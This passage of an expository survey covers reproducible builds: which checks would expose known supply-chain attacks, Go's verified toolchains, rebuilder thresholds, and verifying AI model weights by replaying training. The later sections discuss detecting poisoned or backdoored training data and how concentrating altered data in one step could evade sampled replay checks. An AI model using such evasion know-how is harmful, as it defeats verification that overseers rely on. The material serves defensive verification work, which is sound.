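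The simple check on signed records would not stop all of these worms. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance (a signed record of origin). A rebuild would not expose malicious code in the revision listed in the record, because the rebuild would contain it too. But if the attacker changed only the automated release process, a rebuilder who uses the language's standard commands would get a clean package that doesn't match the published one. Solarin and colleagues chose standard commands partly for this reason.

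The worms can also infect rebuilders. If a developer built a program with an infected package, a rebuilder who recreates the recorded environment installs that package too, and its script runs on the rebuilder's machine. Sygnia has seen a similar effect at companies that used their own infected packages internally and risked reinfecting themselves while restoring their systems. A rebuilding machine should therefore hold no publishing keys.

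### Which check would have exposed which attack

The table assumes that the builds were reproducible and that the person making the check had the source code. "Archive comparison" means comparing the published source archive, or the npm package, with the repository. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) here means Wheeler's test applied to the compiler alone. All the entries describe what a check would have found if someone had run it.

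| Case | Independent rebuild | Archive comparison | DDC | Source review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Yes, on a clean machine | No, the source was clean | No, the compiler was clean | No |
| Induc | Yes, with a clean copy of Delphi | No, the source was clean | No, the virus was in a library | No |
| XcodeGhost | Yes, with Apple's copy of Xcode | No, the source was clean | No, the extra code was in a library file | No |
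| xz | Not from the release archive; yes from the repository, where the backdoor was active | Yes, among harmless differences | No | Only if someone read the archive's build scripts or recognised the test files |
| axios | Yes, from the last genuine revision | Yes | No | No, the repository was clean |
| Shai-Hulud | Yes, unless the malicious code was also in the repository | Yes, with the same exception | No | Only if the malicious code was in the repository |

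DDC applied to the compiler alone would have exposed none of the six compromises. If the tester counted libraries as part of the compiler, as Wheeler allows, DDC could have caught Induc and XcodeGhost. For Induc, though, recompiling one library and comparing the result would have been enough.

### Do easier attacks make this defence a low priority?

The cases suggest an objection to this work, which is that the time might be better spent on protecting maintainers' accounts and reviewing code. An attacker who can take over a popular package with a fake video meeting has little reason to build a self-reproducing compiler. None of the six attacks used one, and Malka and colleagues say that few documented or studied implementations exist. Making Debian reproducible has taken more than a decade and thousands of bug fixes. In the comment *Long battle*, cen (2025), the developer who noticed the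 failed rebuild of grep on Arch Linux, expected a complete chain of independently verified software to take at least another ten years. cen also calls malicious changes to the source code probably the hardest threat to fight, and a rebuild does not address those.

Rebuilding defends against more than exotic attacks. Solarin and colleagues distinguish attacks on the build from attacks that use stolen credentials to publish a malicious file, and note that in recent npm and PyPI incidents of both kinds, the published file differed from the reviewed source. Comparing the published file with a rebuild from that source can therefore catch both kinds. The table supports this, since a rebuild from the right source would have exposed at least some versions of every attack in it.

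The list of known cases may also understate the harder attacks, because it includes only attacks that were found. FireEye found SUNBURST because the intruders had also broken into FireEye, and Freund found the xz backdoor because it was slow. Patient, well-funded attackers do take the harder routes. The MITRE entry reproduced in Glexia's *SUNSPOT* attributes that program to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. However, nobody can count undetected attacks, so the possible undercount is a reason for caution, not evidence that compilers carry backdoors.

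The reply is weakest for npm, where the easy attacks are most frequent. Rebuilders still cannot match most npm packages, so a failure to match means little, and the malicious versions of axios were online for less than three hours. Safer accounts, a waiting period before installing new versions, and refusing releases that lack their usual signed record would currently help npm users more than rebuilding. Debian has already done most of the work of making its packages reproducible, so it can check its build servers by rebuilding with little extra effort. The objection is most convincing against making DDC and bootstrapping from tiny seeds a first priority for an ordinary company. But a distribution's maintainers can do that work once for all their users, and better account security would not remove a backdoor already in their compiler.

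## Who does the rebuilding, and whether users benefit

Méndez Veiga and Hänggi point out that making a package reproducible does not by itself help the people who install it. Someone other than the publisher has to rebuild the package, and the program that installs it has to warn the user or refuse if the results differ. In October 2025, they knew of very few independent rebuilders and no package manager or app store that used the rebuilders' results. The programming language Go comes closest to having both the rebuilding and the check in everyday use.

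### How Go made the build environment irrelevant

Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, the go command has automatically downloaded and run a newer Go toolchain whenever a project needs one. Many developers were uneasy about this because a tampered toolchain could reach their machines without their choosing to install anything. The Go project responded by making its toolchains reproducible and publishing their hashes in a public log.

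Debian records the environment of each build so that others can recreate it. The Go developers instead removed the environment's influence on the result. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, calls a build "perfectly reproducible" if only the source code can change its output, so that building source *s* gives the same output *B(s, e)* in every environment *e* where the build runs. Some changes were simple, such as taking the archives' dates from a file in the source instead of the clock. Others affected what Go shipped. Earlier versions included a precompiled networking library that depended on the build machine's C compiler. Go 1.20 stopped shipping that library, and Go 1.21 builds the whole toolchain without a C compiler.

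Go's build includes the self-compilation test. An earlier release builds toolchain 1 from the new source, toolchain 1 builds toolchain 2, and toolchain 2 builds toolchain 3, which should be identical to toolchain 2. One obstacle was the way the compiler sorts lists of variables, because the sorting library may put items of equal rank in any order. Toolchain 1 used the earlier release's library and toolchain 2 used the new one, so they could order items differently and produce different files. The developers now copy the new library into the source that the earlier compiler translates, so both toolchains use it.

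A published Go toolchain should therefore not depend on which compiler the builder started from. A rebuilder who starts from an unrelated compiler and produces a file identical to the published one has done diverse double-compiling as well as an ordinary rebuild.

Google builds each Go release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine that share little except the type of processor, and publishes it only if the archives match. It also runs a public checking program every night. According to the Go project's *Go Reproducible Build Report* (2026), the 19 January run took just over two hours in a virtual machine. These checks can expose an intruder on one of Google's build machines, but they don't help anyone who distrusts Google, because Google runs them.

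### The log and Ayer's check

The hashes go into the Go Checksum Database, a transparency log whose operator regularly signs a short summary of all its entries. Anyone who kept an older summary can ask for proof that the current log only adds to the old one, so the operator can't quietly change or delete an entry. Before the go command runs a downloaded toolchain, it checks that the log contains the file's hash. Someone who controlled Google's servers could still publish a backdoored toolchain, but its hash would have to appear in the public log, even if they gave the toolchain to only one victim. To hide the hash, they would have to show that victim a different log from everyone else's, which outsiders can detect by comparing summaries.

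Andrew Ayer, who does not work for Google, has monitored the log since 2020 with a service called Source Spotter. Ayer earlier helped develop strip-nondeterminism and disorderfs for Debian. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes how Ayer extended the service to rebuild toolchains. When a new toolchain appears in the log, Source Spotter downloads the source, builds it on a rented cloud service, compares the hashes and publishes any mismatch. By 29 October 2025, it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since Go 1.21.0, for every operating system and processor type.

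Source Spotter needs Go 1.20.14 to rebuild versions 1.21 to 1.23. To produce it, Ayer used a C compiler to build Go 1.4.3, used that to build Go 1.17.13, and used that to build Go 1.20.14. Ayer repeated this process on two Linux distributions, Debian and Amazon Linux, using both of the widely used C compilers GCC and Clang. The result was byte-for-byte identical every time. For Go 1.24 and later, Source Spotter starts from a published toolchain that it has already reproduced.

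Ayer concludes that a compiler backdoor is "vanishingly unlikely". This seems fair for a backdoor like Thompson's, since GCC and Clang would both have to contain one with exactly the same effect on Go. But the two compilers may not be fully independent, because distributions can build one with the other. The test also cannot detect malicious code in the source of an intermediate version such as Go 1.17.13. Somebody has to read the old source to rule out this attack, which Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack.

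Ayer is open about other weak points:

- **Apple's signatures.** Google signs the macOS toolchains with a private key, so nobody else can produce identical files. Source Spotter removes the signatures before comparing, using code that Google wrote. Ayer at first had "no clue" whether that code could also remove a backdoor, but later studied the file format and became confident that it does not.
- **The origin of the source.** The log doesn't list the source archives that Source Spotter downloads. Google could put a backdoor into the published toolchain and send Source Spotter, and nobody else, source code that contains the same backdoor. The rebuild would then match. Source Spotter therefore publishes the hash of every source archive it uses, so that others can compare. Another Go expert, Filippo Valsorda, suggested building from Go's public code repository instead, since many developers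 have copies of it.
- **A remaining setting.** Toolchains for 32-bit ARM processors match only if the rebuilder sets a variable called GOARM to 6, or to 7 for Go 1.21.0, which Google built with the wrong value by accident. Go is thus very slightly less than perfectly reproducible in Cox's sense.

The log also contains an entry for "Go 1.9.2rc2", an invalid version number that somebody released by mistake. Nobody can remove the entry, so Source Spotter has to make an exception for it.

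The same log covers Go packages that other people publish. According to Reproducible Builds' *October 2025 report* (2025), Source Spotter can alert developers to unexpected versions of their own packages. After an account theft like the one at axios, such an alert would show the maintainer a release they had not made. Debian has no such log yet, but discussions at a conference that month led to a wiki page describing a possible one.

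### Other rebuilders

Google checks other developers' packages, much as Ayer checks Google's, through a service called OSS Rebuild, which covers PyPI, npm and the Rust registry. If a rebuilt package matches the published one after harmless differences are removed, the service publishes the build instructions and a signed record (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). The package's developer doesn't have to do anything. Other organisations can run their own copies of the service, which would reduce users' need to trust Google.

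OSS Rebuild does not publish a record for a package that contains code missing from its public repository. But a record may also be missing because the service chose the wrong revision, could not build the package, or never tried. Google's *OSS Rebuild* page says the service currently covers only the most popular packages in each registry. Users can therefore learn little from a missing record, although a published one is reassuring. Suozzo adds that monitoring builds could reveal hidden backdoors like the one in xz, since these often behave oddly during a build. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no test results.

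Most rebuilding for Linux distributions depends on rebuilderd, software that volunteers can run for Arch Linux or Debian. Running it well takes a lot of maintenance. Jochen Sprickerhof, who works on Debian's service, says in Reproducible Builds' *Supporter spotlight* (2026) that the service could reproduce about 33% of packages in 2024 and more than 98% by September 2026. Most failures came from the infrastructure rather than bugs in the packages. In one case, the index used to locate old compilers and libraries was missing parts of Debian's archive, and reimporting the data took more than two months.

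Everyone who rebuilds Debian's packages depends on that archive of old toolchains. Sprickerhof would like to end this dependence by rebuilding all of Debian around release time, so that people could reproduce every package in a release using only that release. Rebuilders would then have fewer old binaries to trust, but they would still all use the release's compiler.

### Letting several rebuilders decide

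A user who doesn't want to rely on one rebuilder can require several to agree. In November 2025, kpcyrd announced a tool that adds this rule to apt, Debian's package manager (*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, 2025). The user lists the rebuilders they trust and sets a threshold, such as two out of three. Before apt installs a package, the tool fetches the rebuilders' signed statements and blocks the package if too few rebuilders have reproduced it. Each statement comes from someone who repeated the build, unlike a publisher's signed record of its own build.

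kpcyrd calls the tool experimental. Some important packages, including the Linux kernel, were not reproducible at the time, so users can exempt packages from the rule. Each exemption is a package that an attacker on Debian's build servers could still tamper with. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi seem to have overlooked two earlier experiments, one for apt and one that had offered such thresholds on Arch Linux since 2022. None of these tools is a default, so they protect only people who know about them and set them up. Debian's package listing now includes repro-threshold for forky, the next release, which at least makes it easier to install.

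The threshold protects users only to the extent that the rebuilders fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has put a backdoor in a published package, and that each of three rebuilders has a 1% chance of being controlled by the attacker and confirming the package. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three confirm it is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

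Suppose three honest rebuilders use the same bootstrap seed, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker tampered with it. If the attacker did, the backdoor in the original build came from the seed, and all three rebuilders unknowingly reproduce it. That 1% chance is ten thousand times the chance that three rebuilders are all compromised when each has an independent 1% risk.

A high threshold can also block harmless packages when rebuilders are unavailable. The last column of the table shows how often this would happen if each rebuilder were unavailable 5% of the time, again independently.

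| Confirmations required | Backdoor accepted, independent rebuilders | Backdoor accepted, shared seed | Harmless package blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 1% | 14% |

With these numbers, a threshold of two out of three is a sensible choice against attacks on individual rebuilders, but no threshold reduces the risk from the seed. Ayer's builds with two C compilers address that risk, whereas Debian's rebuilders all install the same compiler, the one listed in the .buildinfo file.

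### What package managers check by default

Even when all the rebuilders agree, their result helps only if the user's computer compares the file it downloaded with the one they checked. In *Package managers have an integrity problem* (October 2026), Ryan reported how 25 popular package managers for programmers handle a swapped file. Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, placed a program between each package manager and its repository and used it to insert malicious code into genuine packages. The attack counted as successful if a sample project then ran the code. The simulated attacker controlled the repository's public servers but not its private signing keys.

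Many package managers can use a lockfile, a list of the exact package versions that a project needs, often with their hashes. Ryan sorted the 25 by how much they relied on one:

| Checks downloads against known hashes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | Go, vcpkg |
| If the project has a lockfile | 9 | npm, Cargo, Yarn |
| With a lockfile and extra steps | 5 | pip, Gradle, Conda |
| Not with a lockfile, or no suitable lockfile | 9 | Maven, Composer, R |

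Only Go checked signatures by default. Six others could if the user configured them to, and the remaining 18 had no signatures to check or no complete way of checking them.

These results apply to the default commands and one typical setup for each program, so a careful team may be better protected. But a lockfile gives less protection than Go's log. It only detects changes made after it was created, so if the repository was already offering a malicious file, the lockfile records that file's hash. The hash also doesn't show that anyone has rebuilt the package. Most of these programs would have to check hashes reliably before they could act on rebuilders' results.

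### Signal on Google Play

App stores can also cause a problem by changing the file after the developer has built it. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, has published reproducible Android builds since 2016. *Reproducible Signal builds for Android* (moxie0, 2016) explains how users could build the app themselves and compare it with the copy from Google Play.

*On android "secure messengers" and reproducible builds (or lack thereof)* (Stegerman, 2022) examined how several messaging apps checked their builds. It concluded that the apps' scripts did not let anyone verify the builds, though the builds may well have been reproducible.

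In October 2025, Signal developer Greyson Parrelli reported that Google Play had begun adding attributes to some of the app's language-related files. According to the explanation quoted by Reproducible Builds, Signal's checking script could skip signature files entirely, but not these files, because the rest of their contents matter. It would have to examine individual differences, which would complicate a short, readable script. Until Signal changed the script, genuine copies of the app failed the check, and users had no easy way to distinguish Google's additions from an attacker's.

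Google Play also assembles a different combination of files for each type of device and may add more files later. In the Reproducible Builds mailing list post *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?*, Fay contrasts this with Debian, where everyone with the same type of processor gets the same package. Fay thinks reproducing what a phone receives is still possible in theory, but doubts that it is practical with so many variations. The variations also make it harder to notice if one person receives a special version, because two phones' files may differ for ordinary reasons.

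### Why developers do the work, and why most don't

Making software reproducible takes developers time, and mostly benefits people who will never ask for it. For *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), Fourné, Wermke and colleagues interviewed 24 people in the second half of 2022, nearly all of them active in making software reproducible. Better software was the main motive for 18 of them. Many felt that the same input should give the same output. Fourteen also mentioned protection against coercion. One developer said that if criminals threatened his children to make him plant malware, he could truthfully tell them that others would notice it.

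Companies, by contrast, wanted builds that always give the same result so that they could store finished parts and reuse them instead of compiling everything again. One participant's company began the work because undeclared dependencies kept breaking its builds, and each time about 500 people could not build anything for half a day. Butler, Gamalielsson and colleagues studied six businesses in *On business adoption and use of reproducible builds for open and closed source software* (2022). The first use they identified, as quoted in a mailing-list exchange with Butler, was checking the binaries that open-source projects distribute.

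The participants in the 2022 interviews found most of the technical problems easy to understand but tedious to fix. Dealing with other projects was often harder. One participant said the most common response to a proposed fix was silence. Others lost enthusiasm because a package they had made reproducible failed again when tested under a new kind of variation. Fourné and colleagues also asked about security incidents that reproducible builds had prevented or caused, and 23 of the 24 participants could not name one. The other cited a Java package whose rebuild differed from the published file because the published file contained the passphrase of the developer's signing key.

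The researchers acknowledge that these were enthusiasts. *They don't care about this* covers a group with a stronger need for reproducible builds but much less interest in them. It concerns software that runs in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the server's owner cannot look into. Before users send private data to an enclave, the processor can give them a signed hash of the program inside. The hash is of little use unless someone can rebuild the program from source and get the same hash.

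The researchers examined 115 such programs. Only 27 came with both source code and a published hash or binary to compare against. They reproduced seven of these from public documentation and three more with the developers' help, but could not reproduce 105 of the 115, or 91%. In one case, the only missing information was the name of the build directory.

They also interviewed 12 developers of enclave software. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority, and seven at first took the word to mean repeating research results or an application's output. Half of the 12 were academics, whose prototypes may never have users, so the interviews probably understate companies' interest. But most of the commercial programs also failed the rebuilding test.

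Participants reported spending moderate amounts of time and money on reproducible builds. One company assigned an employee to the task for five to six weeks. Another participant estimated 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years, including some full months spent on nothing else. That participant's company advertises its reproducible builds, but finds that customers lose interest once they learn what checking involves and are content with a "checkbox". Another developer thought companies would act only after a serious attack.

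The two interview studies suggest that incentives are a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. Developers who already care will do the work unpaid, while companies need a visible benefit, such as faster builds or a customer who insists on reproducible ones. Debian's May 2026 rule gives its package maintainers a different kind of incentive.

### Software without public source code

At least 29 of the 115 enclave programs had no public source code, and the same is true of most commercial software. Only the vendor and parties it selects can rebuild such programs. The vendor can build the program on separate machines and compare the results, as SolarWinds now does. This would expose an intruder who controls one machine, but it doesn't protect customers from the vendor.

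A vendor could also show the source to an auditor, a government or a large customer under a confidentiality agreement. If that party rebuilds the program and publishes the hash, everyone else can check that they received the same file. They still have to trust the auditor's statement, and the vendor will often have chosen and paid that auditor. A transparency log needs only hashes, so it would work even though the source is secret, and it would show whether the vendor had offered some customers a version that the auditor never saw.

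Projects with public source code can run into the same problem if they put a secret into the finished file. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, publishes its source, but its version for Intel's older enclaves contains a signature made with an undisclosed key. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the file or confirm that it matches the public code. The newer version for AMD processors does not have this problem, and *They don't care about this* reports reproducing it from the public instructions.

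Urgent security fixes create a temporary version of the conflict. A developer interviewed for the study pointed out that rebuilders need the source of a fix as soon as it is released, but publishing the source also shows attackers the flaw before most users have updated. A project could give a few trusted rebuilders the source in advance, but its users would depend on selected parties for those first days, as the customers of a closed-source vendor do.

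## Checking model weights by repeating the training

Most AI companies are like closed-source software vendors. Some let anyone download a model's weights but keep at least part of the training data and code secret. As with other software, a signature or hash shows only that the weights file has not changed since the company signed or hashed it. To check whether the weights came from the training the company describes, somebody would have to repeat at least some of that training.

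Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step, the computers take a batch of examples from the training data and measure how badly the model predicts them (the loss). They then work out how each weight should change to reduce the loss (the gradient) and adjust the weights accordingly. The training data, code, settings and random seeds (the starting numbers for random number generators) correspond to the source *s*. The libraries and hardware are the environment *e*, the training run is the build, and the trained weights are the output *B(s, e)*.

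Checking model weights this way is harder than checking software. Programmers can read a program's source code, but the training data for even a small language model runs to hundreds of billions of tokens (words and pieces of words), too many for anyone to read. Repeating the training can also cost far more than rebuilding a program. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 16,384 GPUs, the highly parallel chips that do most AI training, and cost an estimated $60 million to $120 million. Differences are also harder to interpret. When two Debian packages differ, diffoscope can often trace the difference to a single date, but two sets of weights may differ slightly in billions of places, with nothing to indicate which differences matter.

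In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model also produces some of its own training data, because the training rewards or penalises answers the model has just written. Part of the "source" therefore doesn't exist until the build is running. The differences between training runs come from the arithmetic itself, whereas most differences between software builds come from incidental details that developers can remove, such as dates and paths.

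### Why identical runs diverge

Computers usually store the numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2²⁴. The order of the operations therefore changes the result:

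- (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0
- (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

A GPU adds long lists of numbers by splitting them among many workers. Suppose it has to add 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and 1. A single worker adding from left to right loses the first 1 to rounding and gets 1. If two workers take alternate numbers, one gets 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0, the other gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the total is 2. Rounding errors in real training are rarely this large, but sums lose their last digits in the same way, and each training step contains an enormous number of sums.

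The order can depend on the number of GPUs, how they divide the work, and which routine the software picks as the fastest after timing several (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, *CertiSum*, 2026). It can also change from one run to the next on the same machine, because some routines let each worker add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons why results differ when training is repeated on a different type of chip. Some hardware multiplies and adds in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms.

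These differences can grow because a slightly different gradient gives slightly different weights, which then change the gradient at the next step. *DASH* (2026) found that repeating the same gradient calculation changed the result by about one ten-thousandth. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The losses on the two differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1% and at times by 13% to 20%. In another test, they used only AMD GPUs and changed only how the GPUs shared the work. The loss matched an uninterrupted run for 40 steps, then diverged after the first change.

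Both tests used four-bit numbers, which are more sensitive to such changes than the usual 16-bit numbers, but the problem also occurs in other formats. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says that two training runs with only such tiny differences produce meaningfully different models, which give different outputs for individual examples.

A mismatch is therefore as useless a warning to a rebuilder as it was for the password program that contained its compilation date. This time there is no easy fix, because a tool can blank out a date before comparing two binaries but can't remove the rounding errors from a set of weights.

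### Repeatable runs on the same machines

The simplest improvement is to fix the order of the sums. Most training software has a "deterministic mode" for this, which makes a run repeatable on the same machines with the same settings. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training library. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight GPUs, but they say one common way of splitting a model across GPUs needs network settings that cut bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

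Companies have their own reasons to take on the burden of making training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic routines for training and inference (running the finished model), which it says help find hardware and software faults. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that compares two training runs bit for bit and finds the first operation where they differ. The tool has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production, including chips that computed wrong results without reporting an error, and has cut debugging time from days to minutes. As with software builds, the practical benefit may persuade companies that would not do the work for outside checkers.

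Making inference repeatable requires a separate fix. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines investigated why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely next token. The company's explanation, quoted by Willison, is that servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the number of requests in a batch varies with the load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums. Thinking Machines wrote "batch-invariant" routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size.

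*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that, with these routines, the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 runs. Rhyner and colleagues put the original slowdown at a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The developers of the inference program SGLang later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

This also matters for rebuilding weights, because a rebuilder can repeat reinforcement learning only if the model writes exactly the same answers the second time. The SGLang developers and a partner project have made such training fully repeatable. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains how to do this with a model of half a billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

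### Matching weights on different hardware

A deterministic run is enough for a company that checks its own work on its own machines. Outsiders will often have different hardware, so they need software that produces the same bits on their hardware as on the company's.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) described an early method for repeating training exactly on different GPUs in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates with more digits than necessary and then rounds, which usually removes the differences between GPUs. When a result is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that the method fails if the error reaches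 the digits kept after rounding, and that the records take up 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, instead wrote a library called RepOps that performs each calculation in one fixed order on every GPU. It initially worked only with models that fit on a single GPU. For Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that Gensyn released in 2026, Donaghy and colleagues extended the method to a cluster of 48 GPUs. They made these changes:

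- All chips round separately after multiplying and after adding.
- All chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so anyway.
- The program computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.
- The seed and the list of data files alone determine the order of the training examples, however many GPUs share them.
- The machines combine their gradients in a fixed pattern.

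Rhyner and colleagues instead avoided rounding the sums until the end. Their software, CertiSum, uses four-bit numbers. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two, and each number is a small whole multiple of half that scale. The products in a sum are therefore all whole multiples of one tiny unit. If the sizes of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, a 32-bit number can hold every intermediate total exactly, so adding them in any order gives the same answer. On one collection of web text, 32-bit precision was enough for 99.2% of the results. CertiSum checks whether it can rely on the fast 32-bit calculation and computes the remaining results exactly by slower methods.

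The table gives the largest model that each group trained and the slowdown for that kind of training:

| System | Largest model trained | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| RepOps in Arun and colleagues | about 1 billion | NVIDIA GPUs | 1.7 times on a large GPU, 4.7 on a small one |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5 to 7 times |
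| CertiSum | 8 billion, for 200 steps | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 1.1 to 1.6 times for larger inputs |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable because each group used a different baseline. CertiSum's slowdown is relative to ordinary four-bit training, and with larger inputs CertiSum was still at least as fast as the 16-bit training that many laboratories use. Open-1B's slowdown is for eight-bit training relative to optimised 16-bit training. RepOps was about 12 times slower with 16-bit numbers on a single machine.

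CertiSum looks much more practical on these numbers, but it was tested for only 200 steps, while Open-1B completed all 80,957 steps of a real training run. Its developers had to restart the run several times from saved copies, and they compared hashes for the steps they repeated. Open-1B scores well below OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, but it was trained on only a tenth as much text, so the gap doesn't show that reproducibility makes models worse. Its developers blame the smaller amount of text partly on the slowdown.

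A checker also has to trust the software that repeats the calculation. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary. If a hidden fault in RepOps affected both the original run and the replay, the hashes would still match, as they do when two rebuilders share a tampered compiler. Someone could guard against this by writing a second library that follows the same numerical rules, much as Wheeler uses a second compiler. Exact sums make this easier because each has only one right answer, so the second programmer doesn't have to copy the order of the additions. The other operations would still have to follow identical rules.

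### Replaying steps between saved copies

Once a run is reproducible, a checker doesn't have to repeat all of it. At regular intervals, the trainer saves a checkpoint containing the weights and the optimiser state (the running averages the training method uses to adjust its steps). The trainer also publishes a hash for every step. A checker picks a stretch of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the final hash with the published one. If each stretch begins with the hash that ended the previous one, many people can check different stretches and together cover the whole run.

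Open-1B comes with a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program that replays the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single device, adding the gradients in the original order. At the published speeds, one H100, the type of GPU in the cluster, would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for the whole run. Someone checking a step between two checkpoints presumably has to replay the steps since the earlier checkpoint too.

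If checkers replay only part of the run, their chance of finding tampering depends on how many steps were altered. If the trainer altered *k* steps and the checkers replay a random 1% of all steps, the probability of catching at least one altered step is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 63% for 100 altered steps and over 99% for 500, but only 1% for a single step. The trainer must publish the hashes before the checkers choose which steps to replay, or it could repair those steps before they are checked.

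Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, automated this kind of check. Their system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step, enters it in a signed chain of records, and replays about 1% of the steps on the trainer's own hardware. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system added up to 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a 2-billion-weight model split across two GPUs. In tests with altered training data, it almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that researchers consider enough to poison a model.

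In those tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. By the formula above, an attacker who put it all into one step would usually escape detection, though altered data concentrated in this way might not have the intended effect. The system is also less secure than an independent replay because the trainer's own computer does the checking. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the deliberately obscured program that signs the records, but a trainer with full control of that computer has plenty of time to try.

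### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Arun and colleagues first wrote RepOps for Verde, a method that suits a customer who pays others to train a model. The customer gives the same job to two trainers and accepts the model if the hashes of their results match. If the hashes differ, at least one trainer is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out which. Canetti and colleagues had proposed this approach for ordinary programs in 2013.

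Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saved 20 checkpoints:

1. Both trainers send the hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The trainers replay those 400 steps and save 20 new checkpoints. The first differing pair narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one.
3. For that step, each trainer sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication, in a fixed order. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
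4. If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the customer's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the earlier hashes. If they agree on the input but not the output, the referee performs that one operation.

With 20 checkpoints per round, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run, and the checkpoints for a model with 8 billion weights take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the trainers repeat about 1% of the run, but storage rises to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model takes.

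Verde has no tolerance for numerical error, so an honest trainer whose GPU rounded differently would lose the dispute. It also requires at least one honest trainer. If both trainers cheat in the same way, their hashes match and nobody investigates. This could happen without a conspiracy, for instance if both rent machines in the same compromised data centre. Two parties each do the full training, so the method at least doubles the cost, which rules it out for the largest models.

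### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance for error

Before exact replay was practical, researchers tried approximate matching. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer records checkpoints and the data used between them. Repeating the whole training run would take too much computation, so the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts small differences as rounding error. This choice of segments assumes that honest training changes weights gradually and that a forger would have to make a large jump somewhere.

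Arun and colleagues say that later work has demonstrated many practical attacks, and they cite the 2023 paper *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which all seven inventors of the method co-wrote. Two weaknesses are easy to see. A forger who knows how the verifier picks segments can keep the forged changes small, so that the verifier checks only honest parts of the run. Any tolerance wide enough for rounding errors also leaves room for deliberate changes.

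A related method, proof-of-training-data, looks for signs that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the trainer says was used just before it. This can support the claim that the model was trained on the declared data, but Liu and Sharma found that it doesn't reliably detect additional, undeclared data, which is the main concern for someone worried about a backdoor.

### Proofs that reveal no data

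A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes hashes that fix the data and the starting weights. A program then translates each training step into equations and produces a short proof that the trainer knows values that satisfy the equations and match the hashes. Some systems combine the proofs of many steps into one. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first such proof for deep learning.

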